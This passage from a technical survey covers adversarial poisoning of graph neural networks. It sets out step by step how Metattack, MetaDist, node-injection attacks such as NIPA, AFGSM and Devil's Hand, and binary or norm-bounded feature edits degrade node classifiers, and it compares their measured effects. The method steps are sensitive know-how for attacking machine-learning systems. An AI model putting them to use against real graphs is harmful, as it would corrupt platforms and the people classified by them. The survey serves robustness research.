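| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The random attack did more damage than the optimised influencer attack on all three graphs. The same was true for the other two victim models, the Column Network and DeepWalk. In these tests, an attacker who controlled the target and knew only which nodes belonged to other classes was therefore more dangerous than one who controlled five nearby nodes, knew the whole graph and optimised the attack.

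The GCN results on Cora-ML and Citeseer probably include some feature edits, since Nettack normally chooses between edges and features at each step. But edge changes alone can be enough. The attack on DeepWalk changed only edges, and DeepWalk still misclassified almost every target on Cora-ML. PolBlogs has no recorded features, so attacks on it could change only edges.

### Metattack: attacking the whole graph

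Metattack, unlike Nettack, takes retraining into account. In the method that Zügner and Günnemann designed, the attacker treats the entries of A as if they could take any value, and differentiates through the training process:

1. Train a surrogate on the clean graph and use it to guess the missing labels.
2. Train a new surrogate on the current graph, starting from random weights and keeping a record of all 100 training steps.
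3. Compute how the attacker's score O, here the trained surrogate's loss on the guessed labels, would change with each entry of A:
$$\frac{dO}{dA}=\frac{\partial O}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial O}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA},$$
where $\theta_T$ is the set of weights after the last training step.
4. Multiply the result for each pair by $1-2A_{uv}$, which reverses the sign for existing edges because the only possible change there is a deletion.
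5. Flip the permitted pair with the highest value, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The first term in step 3 is an edge's effect on predictions when the weights stay fixed, and the second is its effect through training. Zügner and Günnemann also tested a version that omits the second term. With 5% of the edges in Cora-ML changed, this version raised a GCN's misclassification rate only from 16.6% to 17.2%, while the full method raised it to 24.5%.

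In their comparison of evasion and poisoning damage, a model trained on the poisoned graph was still inaccurate when tested on the clean graph. A victim who discovers the attack and restores the original links therefore also has to retrain the model.

A rough calculation suggests why a global attacker needs to exploit training. Five per cent of Cora-ML's edges is 399 changes. At eight changes per node, as in the averaging example, that would be enough to outweigh the neighbours of about 50 nodes, but Metattack caused about 200 additional errors among the 2,529 unlabelled nodes. A direct attack on one target doesn't need to exploit training, since the attacker can replace most of the target's neighbourhood.

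The damage grew faster than the budget at first. On Cora-ML, the misclassification rate was 17.0% with 1% of edges changed, 24.5% with 5% and 34.5% with 10%. On Citeseer, changing 5% of edges made the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignores links. The effect on DeepWalk was even larger on PolBlogs, where its misclassification rate rose from 5.3% to 59.0%, worse than guessing between the two classes.

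When the attacker can add or delete any edge, searching for the best changes also takes a lot of computing resources. Metattack has to score every pair of nodes at every step, and Zügner and Günnemann estimated that an ordinary graphics processor could handle about 20,000 nodes. To attack PubMed, which is about that size, they needed an approximation that stores less of the training record. This version of the attack raised the GCN's misclassification rate from 13.8% to 16.4%.

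### MetaDist: a stronger global attack

Researchers have since improved on Metattack by changing what the attacker tries to maximise. Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, criticise Metattack for assigning each unlabelled node a single guessed class, however uncertain the surrogate is, and for never updating these guesses as the graph changes.

Their attack, MetaDist, uses class probabilities from a second model, the teacher. The teacher starts out trained on the clean graph. At each step, the attacker trains a student model on the current poisoned graph, updates the teacher slightly using the student's training gradient, and flips the edge that should most increase the difference between their predictions. The measure of difference is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

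$$\frac{1}{|V_U|}\sum_{i\in V_U}\sum_c q_{ic}\ln\frac{q_{ic}}{p_{ic}},$$

where $V_U$ is the set of unlabelled nodes, and $q_{ic}$ and $p_{ic}$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to class c for node i.

This measure changes which nodes the attacker targets. With Metattack's loss, a node's gradient has size 2(1 − q), where q is the student's probability for the guessed class. The gradient is largest when q is near zero, so the attacker wastes changes on nodes that the student already gets wrong. With the reverse divergence, the gradient is close to zero for nodes that the student classifies confidently, rightly or wrongly, and large for uncertain ones. Peng and Xu also credit the larger size of these gradients, but the shift towards uncertain nodes is a better explanation, because multiplying every pair's score by the same number would not change which pair ranks first.

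The table gives a GCN's accuracy, in per cent, after changes to 5% of the edges. The fourth column is for the most damaging of the other attacks that Peng and Xu tested.

| Graph | No attack | Metattack | Best other attack | MetaDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.8 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 67.2 |
| Citeseer | 72.1 | 68.3 | 60.5 | 57.6 |
| Cora-ML | 85.6 | 80.6 | 75.4 | 73.8 |
| PolBlogs | 95.2 | 77.6 | 74.0 | 68.1 |

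MetaDist beats Metattack by a wide margin, but it beats the next-best attack by only two or three points on the three citation graphs. These figures should not be compared with results from other studies. On Cora-ML, for example, the GCN's misclassification rate after Metattack was 19.4% in this study, compared with 24.5% in the original Metattack paper.

Most of the attack's improvement over Metattack comes from the new measure of difference. When Peng and Xu replaced it with the standard form of the divergence, the GCN's accuracy on Citeseer rose from 57.6% to 67.4%, close to the Metattack result. Keeping the teacher fixed instead raised accuracy to 61.5%. On Cora, a fixed teacher changed accuracy by only about one point, which is within the variation between runs.

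The attack also transferred to other victim models, with smaller gains. Against a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, MetaDist matched the best earlier attack on Cora-ML. The defence ProGNN was 85.0% accurate on clean Cora, 81.9% after Metattack and 78.7% after MetaDist.

Peng and Xu's attacker can add or delete an edge between any two nodes, limited only by the total budget. Their results therefore give a better estimate of the worst case under free rewiring, but they don't show what the same method could do with a few hijacked accounts.

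### Small budgets and well-connected targets

Recent evidence makes the threat from targeted attacks look more uneven. A May 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues allowed the attacker one to five edge changes per target, instead of a budget that grows with the target's number of links. Of its 453,461 training runs, 354,501 were used to choose model settings, and the rest tested seven attacks against undefended and defended models. Each test used 50 targets that the model had classified correctly, including the ten with the most links and the ten with the fewest.

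The next table shows the percentage of targets misclassified after a single edge change and retraining. The GNNGuard defence removes or weakens links between nodes with dissimilar features. L¹D-RND is a simple baseline that uses no surrogate model or gradients. The attacker picks nodes by their features and number of links, then changes edges to them.

| Graph | Victim | L¹D-RND | Nettack | Highest of all seven attacks |
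|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 15.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Cora | GNNGuard | 6.9 | 7.5 | 10.3 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 16.3 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Citeseer | GNNGuard | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| PubMed | GCN | 9.7 | 34.1 | 35.6 |
| PubMed | GNNGuard | 6.5 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

One well-chosen edge changed the GCN's prediction for about a third of the targets. That fraction overstates the risk to a typical node, because the researchers deliberately included ten targets with the least certain predictions and ten with the fewest links. Some of the errors under GNNGuard may not be due to the attack, since retraining alone can change an uncertain prediction.

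The benchmark also didn't test GNNGuard against attacks fully adapted to it. Such attacks have greatly reduced the measured robustness of other defences. On Chameleon, a graph in which linked nodes often belong to different classes, GNNGuard removed every edge. Attacks on the edges could not then succeed, but the model also lost any benefit from the graph.

Well-connected targets were much harder to attack. Across the undefended models and three citation graphs, the average misclassification rate for high-degree targets (those with many links) ranged from 5% to 28%, depending on the attack. In the original Nettack experiments, by contrast, the share of correct predictions for targets with at least 100 links fell from 1.0 to 0.05, but the budget allowed at least 102 changes for each target. Both results are expected from the averaging example, because the number of changes needed grows with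 the number of neighbours.

The simple baseline, L¹D-RND, had the worst average rank of the seven attacks against undefended models on the citation graphs. But against defended models on the same graphs, it caused the highest misclassification rate in 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Much of the optimised attacks' advantage therefore seems specific to undefended models, which resemble the surrogates used to design the attacks.

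That advantage also depends on the kind of graph. On Squirrel, another graph with many links between classes, one edge chosen by Nettack caused a GCN to misclassify only 2.8% of targets, while PR-BCD, an attack designed for large graphs, caused it to misclassify 70.3%. Nettack had the best average rank on the citation graphs but the second worst on Squirrel and Chameleon, so its results on Cora are a poor predictor of its performance on graphs with many links between classes.

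Retraining added little to these attacks for most targets. When Nettack changed one edge, the average misclassification rate across the citation graphs and undefended models was 27.8% with fixed weights and 32.5% after retraining. This is consistent with the view that targeted attacks work mainly by changing the target's neighbourhood, while global attacks work through their effect on training.

A graph's size protects it from some attack algorithms, but not from an attacker who searches locally. Ngo and colleagues also tested the seven attacks on a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, and only three finished within the 120-hour limit. Excluding surrogate training, Nettack took about 21 minutes to choose one edge for one target. SGA, which searches only a small subgraph around the target, took about half a second. SGA made a GCN misclassify 36.7% of targets by changing one edge per target,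 and 58.7% by changing five.

### Victims that use language models

The choice of node features can also affect how much damage edge changes do. Ma and colleagues replaced conventional features, such as word counts, with vectors from language models. They combined eight ways of producing these vectors with three kinds of GNN and trained the resulting 24 victim models on graphs with poisoned edges and unaltered text.

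Two of the eight methods illustrate the range of results. In TAPE, GPT-3.5 writes an explanation of each text, and a smaller model fine-tuned for the task converts both into a vector. The other method takes vectors directly from LLaMA-2. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that a GCN lost. Nettack made five changes per target, and all targets had more than ten edges. Metattack changed 20% of all edges.

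| Graph | Nettack: conventional | Nettack: TAPE | Nettack: LLaMA-2 | Metattack: conventional | Metattack: TAPE | Metattack: LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 32.0 | 21.3 | 30.2 | 7.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| PubMed | 20.7 | 6.2 | 12.1 | 14.0 | 8.8 | 16.9 |
| Ogbn-products | 11.3 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 18.3 | 11.6 | 4.2 | 9.4 |

TAPE reduced the loss in every case. LLaMA-2 made little difference in some cases and increased the loss in two, so using a language model doesn't guarantee robustness. Ma and colleagues attribute the better results to vectors that separate the classes clearly and retain information about the links.

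The gains look larger when expressed as accuracy. After Metattack on Tape-arxiv23, the GCN was 71.3% accurate with TAPE and 51.0% accurate with conventional features. Ma and colleagues report this as an improvement of 39.78%, which is relative; the absolute difference is 20 percentage points. The GCN with TAPE was already about 17 points more accurate before the attack, so only three or four points reflect greater resistance to poisoning.

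Prior exposure to the benchmark papers and their topics could explain the language models' greater resistance. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned one model, E5-Large, with different amounts of test data in its training set. Including more test data raised accuracy after an attack but hardly affected the proportion of accuracy lost. The resistance persisted even with no test data in the training set, so leaked test data is unlikely to be the main cause.

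A more serious limitation is that the attacks may have been weak. Changing 20% of Cora's edges lowered the accuracy of the conventional GCN by 6.4 points. In Peng and Xu's study, Metattack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by 7.5 points by changing only 5% of the edges. The studies used different model settings, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that the language-model victims have not yet been tested against the strongest global attacks.

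GraphSAGE was the most robust of the three GNN types, and Ngo and colleagues found the same among their undefended models. This makes sense because GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features separate from the average over its neighbours, so an attacker cannot dilute those features by changing the neighbours.

When a language model computes node features from text, the attacker can also poison the graph by editing that text. Attacks on the text alone did less damage than attacks on the links, but the two worked well together. On PubMed, a GCN using E5-Large vectors was 84.7% accurate after Metattack and 77.1% accurate when the attacker also rewrote texts. With conventional features, accuracy fell only from 74.1% to 73.4%. The language model's advantage therefore shrank from about 11 points to 4, so results from attacks on links alone overstate its benefit against an attacker who can also edit text.

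### Adding only, deleting only and free rewiring

Most of the attacks above can both add and delete edges, but some real attackers can do only one. Zügner and Günnemann recorded how Metattack divided its changes on Cora-ML, in per cent:

| Change | Nodes of the same class | Nodes of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edge added | 9.4 | 71.4 |
| Edge deleted | 15.3 | 3.9 |

About 81% of Metattack's changes to Cora-ML were additions, mostly between classes, as homophily would suggest. This doesn't mean that an addition does more damage than a deletion. Cora-ML has nearly 500 unlinked pairs for every edge, so an attacker who flipped pairs at random would almost never delete anything. Only 0.2% of pairs had an edge to delete, yet deletions made up 19% of Metattack's changes, so existing edges were unusually good targets.

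Class labels only partly explain which edges Metattack changes. DICE makes only the two most common kinds of change in the table and picks the edges at random, but it did far less damage than Metattack. The other two kinds made up 13% of Metattack's changes. Zügner and Günnemann found that Metattack's added edges tended to join nodes that were far apart and had few links, but the tendency was too slight to clearly distinguish these edges from ordinary ones.

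An attacker who can only add edges may do nearly as much damage as one who can also delete them. Structack only adds edges, and it roughly matched Metattack on two of four graphs. Its weaker results on the other two could be due to its lack of features and labels rather than the lack of deletions. None of these studies ran the same algorithm under all three permissions, so their results don't separate the two explanations.

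Deletion-only attackers have far fewer options. A direct attacker can delete only the target's existing links, and Metattack's rules also forbid removing a node's last link. If the target's features and all its neighbours indicate the correct class, as in the averaging example, deletions may never change the prediction. Deletions work better when the neighbourhood is already mixed, as with paper 2 in the four-paper example, where one deletion changed the prediction.

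## Adding new nodes and linking them to the graph

An attacker who cannot change other people's accounts or links may still be able to open new accounts. In a node injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes with their own features and links, but leaves the original nodes and the links between them unchanged.

### The enlarged adjacency matrix

Suppose the graph has n original nodes and the attacker adds m. The changed matrices are

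$$A'=\begin{pmatrix}A&E\\E^{\top}&O\end{pmatrix},\qquad X'=\begin{pmatrix}X\\X_{\text{new}}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The block A holds the links between original nodes and stays fixed. The n × m block E records which original nodes each new node links to, and the m × m block O records the links among the new nodes. The attacker chooses E, O and the new nodes' features. The number of added edges is the number of ones in E plus half the number in O, because each edge appears twice there. With 28 new nodes in Cora-ML, or 1% of the graph, the attacker can choose from about 79,000 pairs of nodes, compared with 3.9 million under free rewiring.

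The new links change the rescaled matrix $\hat A$, so the original nodes influence one another differently after the attack even though A stays fixed. In the four-paper example, linking paper 2 to a fake paper that contains only the word "prior" lowers paper 1's weight in paper 2's scores from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises paper 2's margin from −0.37 to −0.11. A second fake paper linked to paper 2 raises the margin to 0.06, which changes the surrogate's prediction.

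Now suppose that only one fake paper may link to paper 2, and that any others may link only to that fake. The attacker then needs four fakes to change the prediction, at which point the margin reaches 0.01. This takes twice as many nodes and links as before, but paper 2 gains only one suspicious neighbour. Both calculations keep the surrogate's weights fixed, so they leave out the effect of retraining.

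### Five separate permissions

Attacks called "node injection" can differ in how many nodes the attacker may add, how many links each may have, whether links to existing nodes can be refused, whether new nodes may link to one another, and whether the new nodes carry labels that the victim trains on.

*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced NIPA, a global attack. *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2020) introduced AFGSM, a faster attack on single targets. *GANI* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) presented another global attack, designed to make the new nodes less conspicuous. The table compares these three poisoning attacks with *Devil's Hand*, the attack on locally private graph learning.

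| Attack | New nodes | Links | Links among new nodes | Training labels on new nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPA | 1–10% of the graph | total budget based on the average number of links | yes | yes, chosen by the attacker |
| AFGSM | 10 per target | 20 in total | yes | no |
| GANI | 1–10% of the graph | copied from real nodes, up to twice the average | no | not part of the stated attack |
| Devil's Hand | 0.8 per target | one to each target | yes, at random | yes, random |

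In the main experiments for all of these attacks, links to existing nodes cannot be refused. The label column also matters for defences because Li and colleagues' guarantee for node classification does not cover new nodes with training labels.

### Lowering overall accuracy with NIPA and GANI

NIPA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The attacker starts with unconnected fake nodes that have random labels, then repeats four steps:

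1. Pick one of the fake nodes.
2. Pick any other node, original or fake, and link the two.
3. Pick a label for the fake node from step 1.
4. Train a private copy of the classifier on the new graph. The reward is +1 if the copy now misclassifies more of a set of validation nodes, and −1 otherwise.

Choosing a fake node, a partner and a label one after another keeps the search manageable. With 28 fake nodes in Cora-ML and seven classes, there are about 556,000 combinations, but the program scores only 2,873 options if it makes the choices one at a time.

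For an injected-node ratio r, the attacker adds rn nodes and may add

$$\Delta=r\,n\,\bar d$$

links, where $\bar d$ is the average number of links per node in the clean graph. Sun and colleagues chose this rule to keep the density of the graph roughly constant. It is more generous than it looks. Since $\bar d$ is twice the number of edges divided by n, a ratio of 10% lets the attacker add 20% as many edges as the graph already has. In Cora-ML that means 281 nodes and about 1,600 edges.

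Adding 1% new nodes reduced the accuracy of a GCN trained on the poisoned graph from 85.4% to 79.0% on Cora-ML. Adding 10% reduced it to 69.8% on Cora-ML, and from 85.6% to 69.0% on PubMed. The attack worked better when the researchers first removed some of the graph's original edges, because each original node then had fewer genuine neighbours to outweigh the fake ones.

Optimising the labels contributed little to this. NIPA lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.3 points more than a version that gave the fake nodes random labels, and the variation between runs was often as large. But this comparison doesn't measure how much the attacker gains from adding labels, because both versions put labelled fakes into the training set. Only 10% of the original nodes were in that set, so when the number of fakes equalled 10% of the original nodes, the attacker supplied half the training labels.

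GANI's attacker has less freedom. For each new node, the attacker picks a class at random, then gives the node features typical of that class and as many links as a randomly chosen real node has, up to twice the average. A genetic algorithm then selects the neighbours from original nodes of other classes. It keeps 40 candidate sets of links, swaps links between sets, replaces some at random, and retains the sets that make a surrogate model misclassify the most test nodes. It breaks ties in favour of the set that reduces homophily more.

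The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a GCN lost when the attacker added 5% new nodes. The first three columns of results come from Sun and colleagues, and the last two from Fang and colleagues.

| Graph | Random links and labels | NIPA, random labels | NIPA | GANI | GANI with true test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2.8 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Cora-ML | 3.4 | 9.1 | 10.8 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
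| PubMed | 4.1 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 5.5 |

GANI did about as much damage as random injection did in the older study. The two papers used the same split of the data, and their clean GCNs were almost equally accurate on Cora-ML, so different permissions probably explain much of the gap between NIPA and GANI. NIPA's fake nodes carry training labels, may link to one another, and have noisier features. The attacks also search differently. NIPA's attacker retrains a classifier after each change, while GANI's attacker judges every set of links by its effect on a surrogate with fixed weights, even though the victim will retrain. Metattack lost most of its power on Cora-ML when Zügner and Günnemann left out the effect of training, and GANI may be weaker for the same reason. Fang and colleagues did not run NIPA because its code was not available, so no experiment separates these explanations.

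In the GANI paper's own comparison, GANI was the strongest attack in nearly every case. Its advantage on a GCN was 3.4 points on Cora-ML but only 0.5 on Citeseer. Knowing the true labels of the test nodes helped GANI on all four graphs but gave Metattack no consistent advantage. GANI benefits because its attacker uses class labels to design features, rule out neighbours and score the results.

### Attacking a single target with AFGSM

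AFGSM was designed to avoid both the heavy computation of reinforcement learning and the assumption that the victim accepts the attacker's labels. It adds unlabelled nodes. This is still a poisoning attack because the victim retrains on the graph that contains them, and their features enter the neighbourhood sums of the nodes around them.

The method adds one node at a time. One new node hardly alters the number of links that most original nodes have, so the attacker treats those numbers as constant. With Nettack's simplified surrogate, the target's class scores then become

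$$z'_{v_0}\approx[\hat A^2X]_{v_0}W+\hat e_{v_0}\,\hat e^{\top}XW+\Big(\hat e^{\top}\hat A_{\cdot v_0}+\frac{\hat e_{v_0}}{d}\Big)\,x\,W.$$

Here x is the new node's row of features and d is its number of links plus one. The entry $\hat e_u$ is the rescaled weight of the new node's link to node u, or zero if there is no link. The first term is the target's old score. The second carries the features of the new node's other neighbours to the target, so features can pass between original nodes that share no link. This term is zero if the new node has no link to the target. The third term carries the new node's own features, which can reach the target directly or through a shared neighbour.

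For a given set of links, the scores are linear in the features, so the sign of each coefficient determines whether the attacker should set that feature to 0 or 1. To choose the links, the attacker ranks the original nodes by gradient and connects the new node to the top-ranked ones, up to its link limit. The attacker doesn't need to search over combinations. In an adaptive version, the attacker also retrains the surrogate after adding each node.

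Wang and colleagues gave the attacker ten new nodes and 20 edges for each of 50 targets. The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN classified correctly after retraining. In the last column, Metattack has the same budget and can change only the links and features of the new nodes.

| Graph | No attack | Random injection | AFGSM | Adaptive AFGSM | Metattack, new nodes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
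| Citeseer | 89.2 | 77.2 | 22.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Cora | 92.8 | 86.8 | 30.4 | 21.2 | 18.8 |
| DBLP | 88.0 | 71.2 | 25.2 | 21.6 | too slow |
| PubMed | 90.4 | 84.8 | 15.6 | 13.6 | too slow |

Adaptive AFGSM nearly matched Metattack on the two small graphs. On samples from DBLP, a citation graph with 16,766 nodes, Metattack took about 3,000 times as long as AFGSM and could not handle more than 13,000 nodes. The researchers also ran AFGSM on a graph of 149,177 Reddit posts, optimising only the links and scaling the budget to each target's number of links. This cut the share of correct predictions from 86.0% to 57.2%, while random injection had no effect.

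The budget explains much of the success on the citation graphs. A node in this version of Cora has about four links on average, so ten new nodes can easily outnumber a typical target's real neighbours. Random injection lowered accuracy on DBLP by 17 points, even though twenty random links should rarely reach one particular target among 16,766 nodes. Differences between training runs may therefore account for part of the drop under every attack in the DBLP row.

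Wang and colleagues also tested targets that could not be linked directly to the new nodes, so the attack could reach them only through other nodes. It still changed some predictions but did much less damage, as with the influencer attacks on existing edges.

### Fake users in a private training protocol

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker can inspect the whole graph. *Devil's Hand*, from June 2025, drops this assumption. It attacks a training protocol based on local differential privacy. The server averages the noisy features of each user's neighbours, which cancels some of the noise, and trains a GNN on the averages. The attacker has a list of targets but does not know their features, labels or neighbours, and knows nothing about the GNN.

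The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker registers fewer fake users than there are targets, 0.8 per target by default.
2. Each target receives a link from exactly one fake user. The attacker goes through the list of fakes in order and starts again at the top when it runs out, so some fakes serve two targets.
3. The attacker links each pair of fake users with probability
$$q=\frac{\bar d-2T/m}{m-1},$$
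where T is the number of targets and m the number of fakes. This keeps the graph's average number of links, $\bar d$, unchanged.
4. Each fake user sends the most extreme feature values that the protocol accepts, in the same positions as all the other fakes, and a random label.

Step 3 requires the attacker to know only the graph's average number of links per node. It also lets the attacker build the arrangement from the four-paper example, with one fake next to the target and others behind it. Each fake has an average of about 13 links to other fakes in the Facebook graph, but only 0.2 in Citeseer, where real nodes have few links.

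Step 4 exploits the privacy protection. The server accepts unusual values because honest users send noisy ones. A parameter ε sets the strength of the noise, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Under the default noise method, the protocol accepts values between about −4 and 4 for a single feature when ε is 1, and between −400 and 400 when ε is 0.01, before a rescaling that applies to all users' values. Honest users' reports are spread across this range, while fake users always send a value at one end of it. In one comparison, the average loss of accuracy grew from 3% at ε = 1 to 8.4% at ε = 0.01.

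The main experiments used ε = 0.01 and targeted 9% of the nodes, so the fake users amounted to about 7% of the original users. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the attack on three citation graphs and three social networks.

| Graph | Nodes | Targets, GCN | Targets, GraphSAGE | Targets, GAT | Whole graph, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 84.2 → 66.1 | 82.7 → 62.3 | 83.1 → 67.8 | 77.3 → 62.1 |
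| Citeseer | 3,327 | 76.4 → 62.9 | 71.9 → 55.2 | 77.9 → 54.9 | 64.5 → 60.4 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 81.4 → 74.3 | 78.5 → 55.0 | 77.7 → 72.2 | 79.1 → 74.3 |
| LastFM | 7,624 | 89.2 → 79.1 | 81.8 → 54.8 | 84.3 → 58.9 | 82.5 → 77.2 |
| Twitch | 4,648 | 61.2 → 58.4 | 61.8 → 56.5 | 64.3 → 62.3 | 53.4 → 51.6 |
| Facebook | 22,470 | 89.1 → 81.2 | 83.3 → 73.9 | 83.6 → 73.4 | 88.4 → 83.2 |

On average, accuracy on the targets fell by about 10 points for the GCN, 14 for the GAT and 17 for GraphSAGE. GraphSAGE handles a node's own features separately, which helped against rewiring but probably doesn't help here, because the server has already mixed in the neighbours' features before the GNN receives them. Twitch has two classes, and the GCN was only 53.4% accurate across the graph before the attack, so the small losses there are not evidence of robustness.

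The damage spread well beyond the targets. On Cora, the targets' errors can explain less than two points of the 15-point loss across the whole graph. The rest must come from other nodes, which the fake users affect through repeated averaging and training. The tables compare the attacked graph only with the clean one, so they don't separate the effect of extreme values from the effect of adding fake users with random labels.

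Two studies from 2026 consider similar attackers. *Trust-But-Verify* divides the attack into three strategies, one each for the fake nodes' features, their links to targets and their links to one another. It also proposes a protocol meant to resist the attack. In *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks*, the attacker gives the new nodes random features and labels and links them to the nodes with the most links. The attacker needs to know which nodes those are, but not any node's features. Well-connected nodes are hard to misclassify, as the rewiring experiments showed, but they pass the fake data on to many other nodes.

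### Injection studies that measure evasion

Much of the work on node injection studies evasion, where the attacked model is already trained. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, introduced G-NIA, which adds a single node at test time. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, inject nodes to change how a fixed model classifies whole graphs. *JANUS* (2025) and *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) also study evasion, as does *PEANUT* (2026), which adds nodes to the input of deployed models. Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, also attack a trained model, adding one node with one link and using the model's scores as feedback. These studies report high success rates, but a model that is retrained may respond quite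 differently.

Fang and colleagues adapted G-NIA to global poisoning, added 5% new nodes to PubMed and retrained a GCN. The attack failed, as the GCN's accuracy rose from 86.5% to 87.1%. Retraining may not be the only reason, because they had also changed the attack's goal from single targets to the whole graph.

### Is injection more realistic than rewiring?

Most injection papers open by claiming that adding nodes is easier for an attacker than changing the existing graph. Sun and colleagues argue that changing existing friendships on Facebook would require an attacker to break into members' accounts or the company's database, or to persuade members to make the changes themselves, whereas anyone can create a profile. Lan and Yuan repeat the argument in 2026, saying that attackers can often create new records where they cannot alter old ones.

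This is a good argument against free rewiring, in which the attacker can connect or disconnect any two nodes, including ones they don't control. It is weaker against other edge attacks. A fraudulent seller can change their own account's links to improve its classification without hijacking any other account, and this is a direct attack in Nettack's sense. Injection helps mainly when the target belongs to someone else.

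An attacker who injects nodes may also need real users to agree to the links. In Sun and colleagues' Facebook example, the attacker manipulates real members into linking to the fake profiles. *Devil's Hand* assumes that some users accept friend requests because they want social influence, but in its formal attack every target gets linked. That assumption is safer where links need no approval. For example, a new paper can cite any older one, and a Twitter account can usually follow a stranger. Even then, the link affects the target only if the model ignores the link's direction, as Kipf and Welling's GCN does. A fake follower would have no effect on the target in a model that used only the accounts a user chooses to follow.

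Node injection studies often make assumptions about the attacker's knowledge that are no more realistic than those in rewiring studies. The attackers in NIPA, AFGSM and GANI all use the complete topology and features. The attacker in *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also has both in full, although the paper calls its setting more restricted than earlier ones. *Devil's Hand* is the only poisoning attack here that assumes less, and its results show that an attacker doesn't need most of this information when the protocol accepts extreme values.

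Tao and colleagues object on different grounds that poisoning studies assume the victim will train on injected nodes with labels, although an outsider may not know how the victim assigns labels. This objection applies to NIPA and *Devil's Hand* but not to AFGSM, whose unlabelled nodes were enough to change most targets' predictions. The evidence that unlabelled injection works is therefore stronger for targeted attacks than for global ones, where fake nodes with training labels caused the largest losses.

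Scale is another difficulty for global attacks. Five per cent of Cora-ML is 140 nodes, but 5% of the Twitter network that Wang and Gong studied would be about a million accounts, each of which costs money.

An attacker who can't change existing links is also weaker. Fang and colleagues restricted Metattack to links between new and original nodes, with 5% new nodes and twice as many links as GANI was allowed. The accuracy of a GCN on Cora-ML fell only from 85.4% to 85.3%. When Hussain and colleagues let Metattack change 5% of the edges anywhere in the same graph, accuracy fell by about five percentage points. The restricted version had to start from copied features and partly random links, so a better adaptation might do more damage. Still, results for attackers who can change any link are a poor estimate of what an attacker who can only add and link new nodes could achieve.

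## Choosing node features, and what binary features rule out

An attacker who adds a node must fill in a new row of the feature matrix X, and one who controls an existing account can edit its row. The values they can enter depend on how the victim stores features. In Cora, each entry records whether a word appears in a paper, so 0.4 would make no sense. In a vector that a language model computes from the paper's text, 0.4 could be an ordinary value. The attacker then has a different problem, because many possible vectors don't correspond to any text a person could write.

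### Counting flips and bounding shifts

The budget Δ counts flips, which suits binary features but works badly for continuous ones. Setting a single entry to a million would count as one change, while moving every entry by 0.001 would exceed almost any budget. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020), which introduced SGA, leaves continuous features out of its experiments for this reason.

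A common alternative is to limit the size of the shift δ, the difference between a node's new and old features. Three measures of size, called norms, are in wide use:

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The same limit allows very different attacks under different norms. With 768 features and a limit of 0.1, an attacker can change every feature by 0.1 under the L∞ norm. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each feature can change by only 0.0036 under the L2 norm and 0.00013 under the L1 norm.

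Xu, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks on Node Attributes in Graph Neural Networks*, measured how the choice of norm affects an evasion attack. They used the language model BERT to turn passages from the text dataset HellaSwag into vectors of 768 numbers, and linked passages with similar vectors. With changes limited to 0.1, a trained model's accuracy after the attack was 95.5% under the L1 norm, 83.3% under L2 and 30.3% under L∞.

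### When a gradient misjudges a flip

A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, but an attacker who edits binary features can only make a large one. Suppose a model's score for the wrong class depends on whether a word is present (x = 1) or absent (x = 0):

$$s(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1-0.5x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.2+0.6x).$$

Adding the word changes x from 0 to 1 and raises the score from 0.1 to 0.4. But the slope at x = 0 is −0.5, so an attacker who relied on the gradient would expect the word to hurt the attack and would reject the flip.

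One solution is to compute the effect of each flip exactly. This is easy with Nettack's surrogate, which has no ReLU step. Flipping feature i of node u changes the target's margin by

$$\pm[\hat A^2]_{v_0u}\,(W_{ic}-W_{ic_{\text{old}}}),$$

where c is the leading wrong class. The sign is plus for adding the feature and minus for removing it. The surrogate's scores are linear in X, so the gradient gives the exact effect of a flip as long as the same wrong class stays in the lead. The wrong-signed gradients that Zügner and colleagues found were for edges, whose effect is not linear.

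In the four-paper example, adding "prior" to paper 2 raises its margin by 0.39, from −0.37 to 0.02, which changes the surrogate's prediction. Deleting "neuron" from paper 2 has the same effect. An influencer attacker who can edit only paper 1 needs to make both changes there, because each raises paper 2's margin by only 0.34.

Integrated gradients offer a way to handle models that aren't linear. The attacker averages the slope over the whole path from 0 to 1, which recovers the true change:

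$$\int_0^1 s'(x)\,dx=s(1)-s(0).$$

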